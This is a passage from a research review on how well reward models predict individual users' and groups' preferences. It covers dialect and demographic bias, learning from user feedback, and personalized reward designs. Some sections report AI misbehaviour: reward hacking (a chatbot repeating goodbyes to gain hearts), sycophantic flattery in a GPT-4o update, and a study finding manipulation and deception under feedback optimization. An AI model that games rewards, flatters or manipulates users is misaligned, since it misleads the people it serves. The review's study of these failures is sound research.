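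To check that the method could find opposite tastes, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data to contain two groups with opposite preferences. Scores fitted to each user then reached 88%, compared with 57% for scores fitted to everyone together, so the method would probably have found real groups this sharply opposed. But the artificial preference was strong, about half as large as the typical difference between two responses in the reward model's internal representation. The researchers say the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or represented differently.

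Adding a personal part to the model, fitted to each user's past choices, might not help with users who choose inconsistently or whose messages leave out what they want. Measuring accuracy separately for each user would include these people, and Community Alignment has enough data to do it. The typical person in that sample has 225 pairs, and a reward model trained on other data could be tested on all of them. The standard error of that person's accuracy would be about three points, small enough to distinguish a user for whom the model is right 45% of the time from one for whom it is right 65% of the time.

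## Are some demographic and language groups predicted worse than others?

Reward models can do much worse for some language groups, as LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did on PPE's Chinese votes. A Skywork model did well on the same votes, so those voters weren't unusually hard to predict. There is much less evidence about demographic groups such as women or Black users, because most studies of these groups don't test whether a model predicts their own choices.

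A model's accuracy is easier to measure for a group than for one person. With 1,000 independent pairs from a group, the standard error is about 1.5 points. But group accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor predictions for people with rare preferences, whatever their demographics.

Researchers have reported three findings as bias against a group: a model predicts the group's choices less accurately, gives lower scores to text associated with the group, or matches the group's opinions less closely. Only the first measures misprediction directly. Suppose a reward model scores every Welsh response two points below its English translation. When a Welsh speaker compares two Welsh responses, the model's predicted choice doesn't change, because both scores fall by the same amount. The lower scores could cause an error only if the user were comparing a Welsh response with an English one and preferred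 the Welsh.

### Accuracy on African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring accuracy for a demographic group. They studied African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They rewrote the requests and responses in 1,843 non-code RewardBench items with a program that applies rules of AAL grammar and pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They then checked whether 17 reward models still scored the chosen response above the rejected one.

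All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions. Accuracy fell by one to seven percentage points, with an average of four, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In the PIN example, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in the original version, but in the AAL version it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied a PIN.

The labels, however, came from the original benchmark. No AAL speakers said which of the rewritten responses they preferred, and not all of the original labels were human choices, because RewardBench counts a stronger AI model's response as better in some pairs. Mire and colleagues assume that rewriting the text doesn't change which response is better. That is reasonable when one response gives away a PIN, but less so when the choice depends on tone.

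Some of the drop in accuracy could also come from the rewritten text being unnatural in ways unrelated to the dialect. AAL-speaking students who checked the pronunciation rules on social media posts rated the results 4.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. A comparison with equally unnatural text in no particular dialect would help separate the effects of dialect and unnaturalness.

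The researchers also compared the scores of AAL and mainstream versions of the same text. On the rewritten benchmark, all 17 reward models scored the mainstream responses higher. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written or spoken the AAL version and other people had translated it, six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they aren't a good test of chatbot responses. But the mixed results suggest that the rewriting program accounts for part of the gap on the benchmark.

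Even when the request was in AAL, the reward models scored mainstream responses above AAL ones. Mire and colleagues see this as a harm to AAL speakers, since an assistant trained on such scores would learn to avoid their way of speaking. But the scores may still match what AAL speakers would choose. Mire and colleagues cite another study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. To find out which responses AAL speakers prefer, a study would need to have them choose between responses to their own requests, and they probably wouldn't all choose the same way.

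### Lower average scores

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, describe their study as a benchmark of group fairness, but the groups are academic fields. They collected 2,000 papers in each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. They had eight reward models score each paper's real abstract as a response to a request to write an abstract for its title. They assumed that the abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average score.

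All eight reward models gave significantly different average scores to the two fields in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs, and most of the models favored similar fields. This doesn't show that they would predict an economist's choices worse than a physicist's, because both responses to an economist's request would get the same bonus or penalty for being about economics, and it would cancel out when the responses are compared.

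Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models on RewardBench are the fairest, but this depends on how they measured unfairness. They divided the largest difference between two fields by the reward model's overall average score. If two fields average 1 and 2, the result is 67%. Adding 10 to every score lowers the result to 9% without changing any prediction. One reward model's result was −112%, presumably because its average score was below zero. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on RewardBench, had the second-smallest difference by this measure but the second-largest by a standard statistical test that isn't affected by adding the same number to every score.

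### The same response with a different user

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran a more informative test of scores. They kept the response identical and changed only a demographic detail in the request, from white to black or from male to female. They used requests where they judged that the detail shouldn't affect the answer, such as one for cooking instructions. An assistant wrote 16 responses to each version of the request, and the researchers discarded those that mentioned race or gender. They then scored each remaining response under both versions with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

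| Change in the request | Share of comparisons in which the white or male version got the higher score | Average advantage of the white or male version | Advantage for responses written for the white or male version | Advantage for responses written for the black or female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 69.0% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gender | 73.8% | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The average advantage has no effect on predictions, though it looks unfair. This is because when a woman compares two responses to her own request, both responses' scores carry the same penalty.

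The last two columns matter more because they differ. A response gained more from the male version of the request if the assistant had written it for that version. Demir and colleagues call this the own-prompt bonus, and it can change which response scores higher. Suppose a response written for the male version and another written for the female version score equally when the user is a woman. When the user is a man, the response written for the male version will lead by 0.29 on average (0.38 − 0.09, before rounding). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead gives a 57% chance that he prefers it. The same calculation for race gives 54%. An effect of this size could reverse a close prediction but not a confident one.

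Nobody chose between these responses, so the test can't show whether the bonus makes predictions worse. If women and men prefer slightly different cooking instructions, the bonus could improve predictions. But a small bias can accumulate when developers train an assistant on the scores. Demir and colleagues trained a small assistant this way, and its answers to the two versions of a request became less alike. Language-model judges also found more stereotypes, differences in tone and needless remarks about race or gender. A modified training method, which compares the two sets of answers under the same version of the request, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

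### Matching a group's opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions reward models favor. The main data were answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with respondents sorted into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, religion and region. Elle had seven reward models score each possible answer to each question, then converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched each group's real answers, with 1 as a perfect match.

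The overall match depended mostly on which reward model was used. In a similar comparison with PRISM participants, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. The reward models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best.

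A reward model can match one group's opinions better than another's and still predict its members' answers less accurately. Suppose a question has two answers and a group splits 60% to 40%. A reward model that also gives 60% and 40% matches the group perfectly, but its preferred answer is right for only 60% of the group. If another group splits 95% to 5% and the reward model gives 70% and 30%, the match is only 0.75 out of 1, yet the preferred answer is right for 95% of the group. Choosing a response also differs from answering a survey, since someone who opposes a law may still want a neutral summary of it.

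Elle then tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding demographic information to the prompt. One version described the person, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and a third gave the information as a survey question with its answer. The effects were small, and the reward models usually matched the groups better without these additions. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers trained them to score responses, not to follow instructions about whose view to take. Newer models might respond differently.

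The groups that models match best also vary from one test to another. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 language models with 971 annotators who had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails or the intimacy of tweets. Averaged over the three tasks, the models came closest to white annotators and to those with a college degree, whereas Elle's reward models came closest to people with less education. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, compared models with annotators from several world regions. Models profiled on three datasets other than the one the annotators had labeled matched men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa least and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most. When the models were profiled on the annotators' dataset instead, the closest groups varied from model to model. A developer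 therefore can't assume that a model that matches a group poorly on one task will also match it poorly on another.

### When both responses express the same values

Even a test on people's own choices can miss a difference between groups if the responses are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, a religious user has to choose by something else, such as length. The choice then doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a religious reply, and a reward model can predict it correctly without having learned that preference.

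The share of test pairs whose replies express different values can make a large difference to measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model always favors secular replies over religious ones, a religious user always picks the religious one, and the model is right about 70% of the user's choices when both replies express the same values. If one test pair in ten offers a religious and a secular reply, the measured accuracy is 63%. If half of the pairs do, it is 35%.

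Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country, to find out how often AI models offer such contrasts. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared two responses that expressed opposite values and one that was balanced. The fourth was an ordinary response from Llama 3.3.

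The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. A choice at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a choice at the opposite end 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices' scores.

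In every country, people's scores centered on "balanced" but varied widely. The researchers then had 21 AI models answer the same requests, and a GPT-4o judge placed the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner. To measure the overlap, Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

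The main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama response, and so excluded some of the evidence that people liked what AI models usually write. The 41% doesn't mean that the other 59% would dislike the models' answers, and it isn't a prediction accuracy.

Some of the variation between people also comes from chance. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, roughly seven per dimension. Someone who picked randomly among the three prepared responses would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 over seven choices. The models' scores are averages over more requests, so they would vary less even if the models had no consistent values. But chance can't explain why the models' scores all fell in the same corner. When an AI model wrote four responses to a request in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional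 values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

The remedy is to generate deliberately varied candidates. Normally, a model writes each response independently and often repeats the most typical answer. Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four responses together, with the instruction to "represent diverse values." The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

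The researchers tested whether deliberately varied responses help a model learn what people want, using simulated preferences on PRISM's requests. A GPT-4o judge picked the response that better expressed a given value, such as tradition, and they trained assistants on those picks. Assistants trained with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, expressed the value hardly more than before. Those trained with deliberately varied responses from a single model beat the original assistant about 70% to 90% of the time. Using many models to write the candidate responses therefore doesn't guarantee variety.

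The studies that found no large group of PRISM participants with opposite tastes could have missed one because the responses were similar. But Eldagla and colleagues also found no benefit from individually fitted scores in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built with deliberately different responses, so similar responses can't be the whole explanation.

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants from the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how much people disagree. Participants wrote all the follow-up messages, but the researchers wrote some of the opening requests, so only some of the comparisons are users' own choices.

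Responses written to differ in values are less useful for estimating how often a reward model errs in everyday use. Users usually see responses that weren't written to differ this way, so a test made up of such pairs would exaggerate how often differences in values matter. A developer would need both deliberately different and ordinary pairs, and should report accuracy on each separately.

### How much do demographics tell us about one person?

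A real difference between groups may do little to help predict individuals' choices. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group prefer response A. Without knowing which group a user belongs to, we would be right 50% of the time. Knowing the group raises that to 60%. But if 70% of one group and 55% of the other prefer A, the best guess is A for everyone, so knowing the group doesn't help.

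Ryan and colleagues tested this on PRISM by giving language-model judges the demographic details that participants had supplied.

| Judge | Accuracy without demographics | Accuracy with demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 1.2 points. Including demographics was clearly associated with higher accuracy only for the smallest judge, which was barely better than guessing without them. Even that gain may not come from the demographics, because the judges that received them also used a different prompt. The benchmark's filters keep all these scores low, but fine-tuned reward models given no information about the user still reached 62% to 64%. Training on PRISM participants' general preferences helped far more than providing each user's demographics, and Ryan and colleagues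 found that people's past choices were also more useful than their demographics.

Demographics also explain little about how people use a rating scale. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could explain the personal slopes and offsets fitted to PRISM participants' ratings. After a correction for testing many combinations, only the link between gender and how high people's ratings were overall remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

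Telling a judge someone's demographics can even make its predictions worse. Occhipinti and colleagues had their models judge each text again as a member of a given group. This barely changed the average match with annotators for instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use as judges, but it worsened their match with Black annotators, mostly on offensiveness.

Adding "Black" to the prompt raised the models' ratings of how offensive comments were by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Black annotators' ratings were only 0.05 above the overall average. Adding "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.04, although women's ratings were almost the same as the average. The models already tended to rate comments as too offensive, so these increases made the match with annotators' ratings worse. On politeness, where the models' ratings had been too low, similar increases improved the match, even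 for groups whose ratings were no higher than average. An improvement after adding demographics is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how a group differs from everyone else.

A reward model that relied on demographic profiles could get better at predicting a group's average but worse at telling its members apart. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that such profiles brought five of seven language models closer to the average values of the groups described, but also made the models' simulated users more alike. This happened for 69% of users even with Qwen2.5-7B, whose match with the group averages got worse.

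## Does training on users' own feedback predict them better?

There is no good evidence yet that reward models trained on users' own feedback predict one person's choices better than models trained on annotators' labels do. User feedback can predict very well which version of an assistant will get the most favorable reactions. Users also tend to reward cheerful and agreeable responses, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to favor flattery.

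### Predicting heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This link was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up ratings. However, it may exist only because people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

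About 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers built a training set of one million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10% so the model would see enough of them. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the response, and a label showing whether the response got a heart. A missing heart therefore counted against a response, although most people never react to responses they like.

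Users give a heart to a single response, whereas the Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs of responses to the same request. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labeled it good or bad. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs. The result may not carry over to hearts, because every response in the experiment had a clear label and a response without a heart doesn't.

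The heart model scored a randomly chosen response with a heart higher than one without a heart 85% of the time, in a test on 5,000 conversations that took place after the training data ended. The two responses generally come from different conversations, so this figure is not pairwise accuracy on replies to the same message. The model could do well by recognizing that people give more hearts in friendly chats than in requests for facts, even if it couldn't tell which of two replies a user would like better.

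In the next test, the heart model scored responses from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 requests. Each version's average score was then compared with the change in how often users gave hearts when they tried that version, and the correlation was 0.95.

Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot using the heart model together with a helpfulness model and a safety model, both trained on annotators' labels. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to the heart model, and randomly assigned each user to one.

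| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe responses on a safety test | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even the 28% increase means only about 280 more per million messages. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the 28% increase. The real uncertainty is greater because one user can send many messages.

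The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The larger fall, 0.25, corresponds to a 56% chance that an annotator would prefer a response from the version trained without hearts, and the smaller fall corresponds to a 52% chance.

The goodbyes came from the training data. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user typed only gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

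Most of the visible change was in tone, with responses becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Why an average is easier to predict than a person

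The 0.95 correlation is for averages over 10,000 requests, where errors about individual responses largely cancel out. The same happened with the Skywork model, which ranked AI models well but came last at predicting individual votes.

Differences between people can cancel out too. Suppose the heart rate is 0.10% for all users, and a more cheerful version of a chatbot raises it to 0.14% among 60% of them and lowers it to 0.07% among the other 40%. The overall rate rises to 0.112%. A model that forecasts a 12% increase predicts the overall change exactly but gets the direction wrong for 40% of users.

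Even for a single message, if a developer used the heart model to predict whether a response would get a heart, its "yes" predictions would usually be wrong. The model has an 85% chance of ranking a response with a heart above one without, which is consistent with flagging half of the responses that get hearts and 7% of those that don't. In 100,000 messages, about 100 of which get hearts, that would mean about 50 correct flags and 7,000 incorrect ones.

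Rare reactions are also an indirect record of what people like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction such as a like or a copy as the joint result of two things, whether the user likes the response and whether they bother to react:

P(reaction) = P(likes the response) × P(reacts, if they like it)

Suppose 80% of users like an answer about tax, and one in 1,000 of those users gives it a heart. Half of users like a warm goodbye, and one in 100 of those gives it a heart. The tax answer then gets hearts from 0.08% of users and the goodbye from 0.5%, so a model trained on hearts would score the goodbye far higher, even though fewer people like it.

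### Learning from follow-up messages

Far more users write another message than click a reaction, and what they write can reveal whether the last response was any good. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on such messages from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% were negative about the previous response, 1% were positive, and 82% expressed no clear opinion. The researchers turned the messages into labels in four steps:

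1. **Sort the messages.** The language model gpt-oss-120b assigned each one to one of five categories: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement or clear satisfaction. It chose "unclear" unless there was strong evidence for something else.
2. **Recover hidden approval.** An unclear message became positive if it closely resembled a clearly positive message within two turns of it. This added about 12,300 positive labels.
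3. **Correct unfair complaints.** Users sometimes complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request. The researchers corrected 572 such labels.
4. **Drop what remained unclear.** This left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

The reward model learns to estimate the probability that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is:

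score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 62.5% on PPE's votes. Of the eight conventional reward models that Peng and colleagues tested, four scored higher and four lower, with scores from 59.2% to 64.6%. Matching these models without collecting preference pairs is useful to a developer, but the result is not evidence that users' messages predict users' votes better than preference pairs do.

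The conventional models were also built on different language models, which makes the comparison less informative. A newer Skywork model built on the same language model as WildReward-8B scored eight points higher, but it was trained on about 140 times as many examples, possibly including Arena votes, so its lead doesn't show that users' messages are a worse source of labels either.

WildReward did better than the conventional models on questions with verifiable answers. It scored 65.6% on the correctness part of PPE, compared with 64.4% for the best conventional model. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues attribute this to users' complaints about long answers that turn out to be wrong.

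Some of the labels may also reflect the language model's judgment rather than the user's. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to use its own assessment of the response, marking a good one as positive and a poor one as rejected. A capable model's judgments of correctness could have improved WildReward's results on these particular tests.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether reward models could predict how users had reacted to 948 responses in conversations kept out of training. WildReward did much better than the conventional models, but the test favored it. The labels came from much the same process as its training labels, and the test compared scores across different requests, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't prepare a model for. Two of the researchers also read the complaints and removed those that reflected personal preference, which they counted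 as noise. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model predicts personal taste.

Developers who train on users' feedback still have to decide which complaints to accept, and that decision can greatly affect a model's accuracy. The 572 corrected labels were only 0.3% of the data, but without the correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy on requests that an assistant should refuse fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%.

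With the same amount of training data, drawing it from ten times as many users produced models that were more accurate on RM-Bench. That suits a model meant to learn what people generally want, but learning what one person wants requires many labels from that person.

Programmers' follow-up messages show a similar imbalance. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a language model labeled messages that software engineers had sent to a coding assistant at work. About 77% were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive. The model separately recorded whether each user's verdict was fair.

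The team trained an assistant directly on this feedback, making responses that drew praise more likely and those that drew complaints less likely. It solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same kind of conversations. Users' complaints therefore contain information about errors. But the tests checked only whether the code worked, so they don't measure whether the engineers would have preferred it.

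### Who gives the labels, or what they label?

To find out whether users' labels are better, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same responses, once with labels from the people who made the requests and once with labels from outsiders, and test both versions on the users' held-out choices. No published study appears to have done this. Meta's hearts and WildReward's messages also differ from annotators' comparisons in topic, amount of data and kind of label, so researchers can't yet tell how much depends on who gave the labels.

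*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's labels, starting each time from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and tested how well each reward model predicted the two researchers' preferences on 80 requests kept out of training.

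| Source of training ratings | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Training a reward model on a researcher's own ratings instead of their colleague's improved accuracy by 1.9 points for one researcher and 5.3 for the other. There were at most 800 test pairs, all from the same 80 requests, so the smaller difference could easily be chance. Ratings from language models were a much worse substitute than the colleague's, but the language models scored the ideas on several set criteria instead of giving one overall opinion. The reward models trained on their ratings also received a literature review as input, which the other two reward models didn't.

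The requests came from users of a research tool, and Gu and colleagues do not say that either researcher wrote any of them. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to have a particular person's ratings, but not how much it helps to know why a request was made. An annotator who shares a user's training and interests may provide most of the benefit of the user's own labels, at least for a specialized task like this one.

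A fair comparison would also need to account for the careless votes that Cai and Li try to filter out.

### Do users reward flattery?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after the rollout finished. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

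OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of it they caused.

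Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. A reward model that predicted those users' reactions perfectly would also have favored the update, so more accurate prediction doesn't protect against flattery if people choose flattering responses.

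Ratings of other assistants show a similar tendency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, reports that users rated conversations more favorably when the conversations could distort their beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and usually involved validating what the user already believed.

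In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people's choices favor responses that agree with the user, both in general and when the user is wrong. They used Arena votes, Community Alignment, and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers act as users and pick the more helpful response. They had a language model identify claims in the users' messages, judge whether each was valid, and rate how far each response agreed, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

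| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When one response agreed with the user more than the other did, people chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena. So overall, Arena's users didn't prefer agreement more than the crowdworkers did. Much of this preference was also reasonable, because it was often strongest when the user's claim was valid.

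Arena voters look worse on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. The gap was +23.4 points on Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is the strongest sign in the study that users reward flattery about their own conduct. But some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' categories have little more than 100 examples, and a gap based on so few would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. The topics and responses also differed between datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who was choosing.

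The researchers examined the labels without training a model on them. Their figures suggest that users' votes modestly favor agreement overall and may favor it much more strongly in a few kinds of conversation. Training could still amplify a modest preference, as it did with Meta's goodbyes.

### Combining users' feedback with other scores

Using annotators instead of users wouldn't remove the problem, since HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also favored agreement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on simulated users' feedback could produce harmful behavior such as manipulation, but its authors expect any kind of feedback to be imperfect and open to gaming.

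Language-model judges can introduce flattery without any feedback from people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness, and had a language model write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views." For each value, the researchers trained one small assistant with these instructions and another with instructions that favored the opposite. The assistants trained to favor the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favor the opposites. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions.

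A developer can instead combine scores with different weaknesses. Meta's version with the lower weight on hearts kept most of its helpfulness score and didn't repeat its goodbyes, though it still used "bye" almost three times as often as the original. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, counting the heart score only for responses that the helpfulness model scores highly. A warm goodbye would then earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

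How rewards are weighted matters as much as which ones are used. OpenAI was already combining several rewards when its update went wrong, and adding another weakened the one that had been limiting flattery. The company then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when users' ratings look good.

A combined score is also no longer a prediction of what the user would choose. If a user prefers a flattering response but the helpfulness model scores an honest one higher, the combined score may rightly favor the honest one and still mispredict the user's choice. A developer who wants to know both what users will choose and what is good for them needs to keep the two scores separate and test each against its own evidence.

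## Does giving the model information about the user improve its predictions?

Information about the user can improve a reward model's predictions, but the gains for real users have been modest. On Arena votes and PRISM ratings, several personalized reward models did worse than a non-personalized one trained on more data. A newer design, P-GenRM, beat that non-personalized model by 2 to 5.5 points. Gains are often much larger with simulated users, who disagree sharply with one another and never contradict themselves.

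### Fitting a score to each user

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe one of the simplest designs. A shared model measures every response on a set of features, and each user has a weight for each feature. The user's score for a response y to a request x is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 × φ_1(x, y) + w_u2 × φ_2(x, y) + …

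Suppose there are only two features, detail and warmth. Ana has weights of 1 and 0.5, so she likes both. Ben has weights of −0.5 and 1, so he likes warmth but dislikes detail.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana has a 73% chance of choosing A and Ben has a 95% chance of choosing B. A non-personalized reward model would have to score the same response higher for both.

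The model learns both the features and each person's weights from choices labeled with anonymous user IDs, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the model fits only that user's weights, which takes far less data than training a whole reward model.

Including the IDs in training matters. Barreto and colleagues also fitted the final layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without IDs, to each simulated user. This did no better than leaving the model unpersonalized. If half of people like a feature and half dislike it, an ordinary reward model is unlikely to learn it, because the feature doesn't help predict the average choice.

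Other designs replace the weights with a different summary of the user:

- **VPL** (variational preference learning) passes the user's past choices through a network that turns them into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The reward model takes the embedding as an extra input, so it needs no further fitting for a new user.
- **PAL** (pluralistic alignment framework) treats each user as a mixture of a few typical users. Someone might be 70% like one type and 30% like another. A new user's choices only have to determine the proportions, but the model will predict someone poorly if no mixture of its types resembles them.
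- **GPO** (group preference optimization) trains a separate network on many people or groups to predict a new choice from a few earlier ones. It learns how to generalize from a handful of examples.

### Describing the user in words

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues developed, produces a written prompt instead of numbers. It has to work out why someone preferred a response, since a vote for a short, friendly answer could be a vote for brevity, for friendliness or for the facts in it. The method has four steps:

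1. **Guess the reasons.** A language model sees a request and two responses, explains which one the user might prefer, and picks one. SynthesizeMe keeps the explanation only if the pick matches the user's real choice.
2. **Test the explanations.** It repeats this with ten random sets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps to predict some other choices by the same user.
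3. **Write a persona.** The language model turns the surviving explanations into a short description of the user.
4. **Pick examples.** With the persona in the prompt, it runs another ten trials to find the most useful past choices to show alongside it.

A judge then reads the persona and the examples before comparing new responses. The checks are sensible but weak, because a typical user has only 5 to 15 past choices to divide between these steps. If four were set aside for testing, a useless set of explanations would have a 1 in 16 chance of predicting all four correctly. Over ten independent trials, the chance of this happening at least once would be 48%.

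The personas contain some information about the person they describe. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched a participant's statement. With Llama 3.3 70B, 56% of personas matched the same person's statement, but about 46% matched a statement by someone else chosen at random. Many personas are evidently general enough to fit a lot of people.

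P-GenRM, from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, generates a new description of the user's preferences for every request, because the same person may want a short answer while driving and a fuller one at home. It uses three of the user's past choices to describe what the user probably wants in that situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them.

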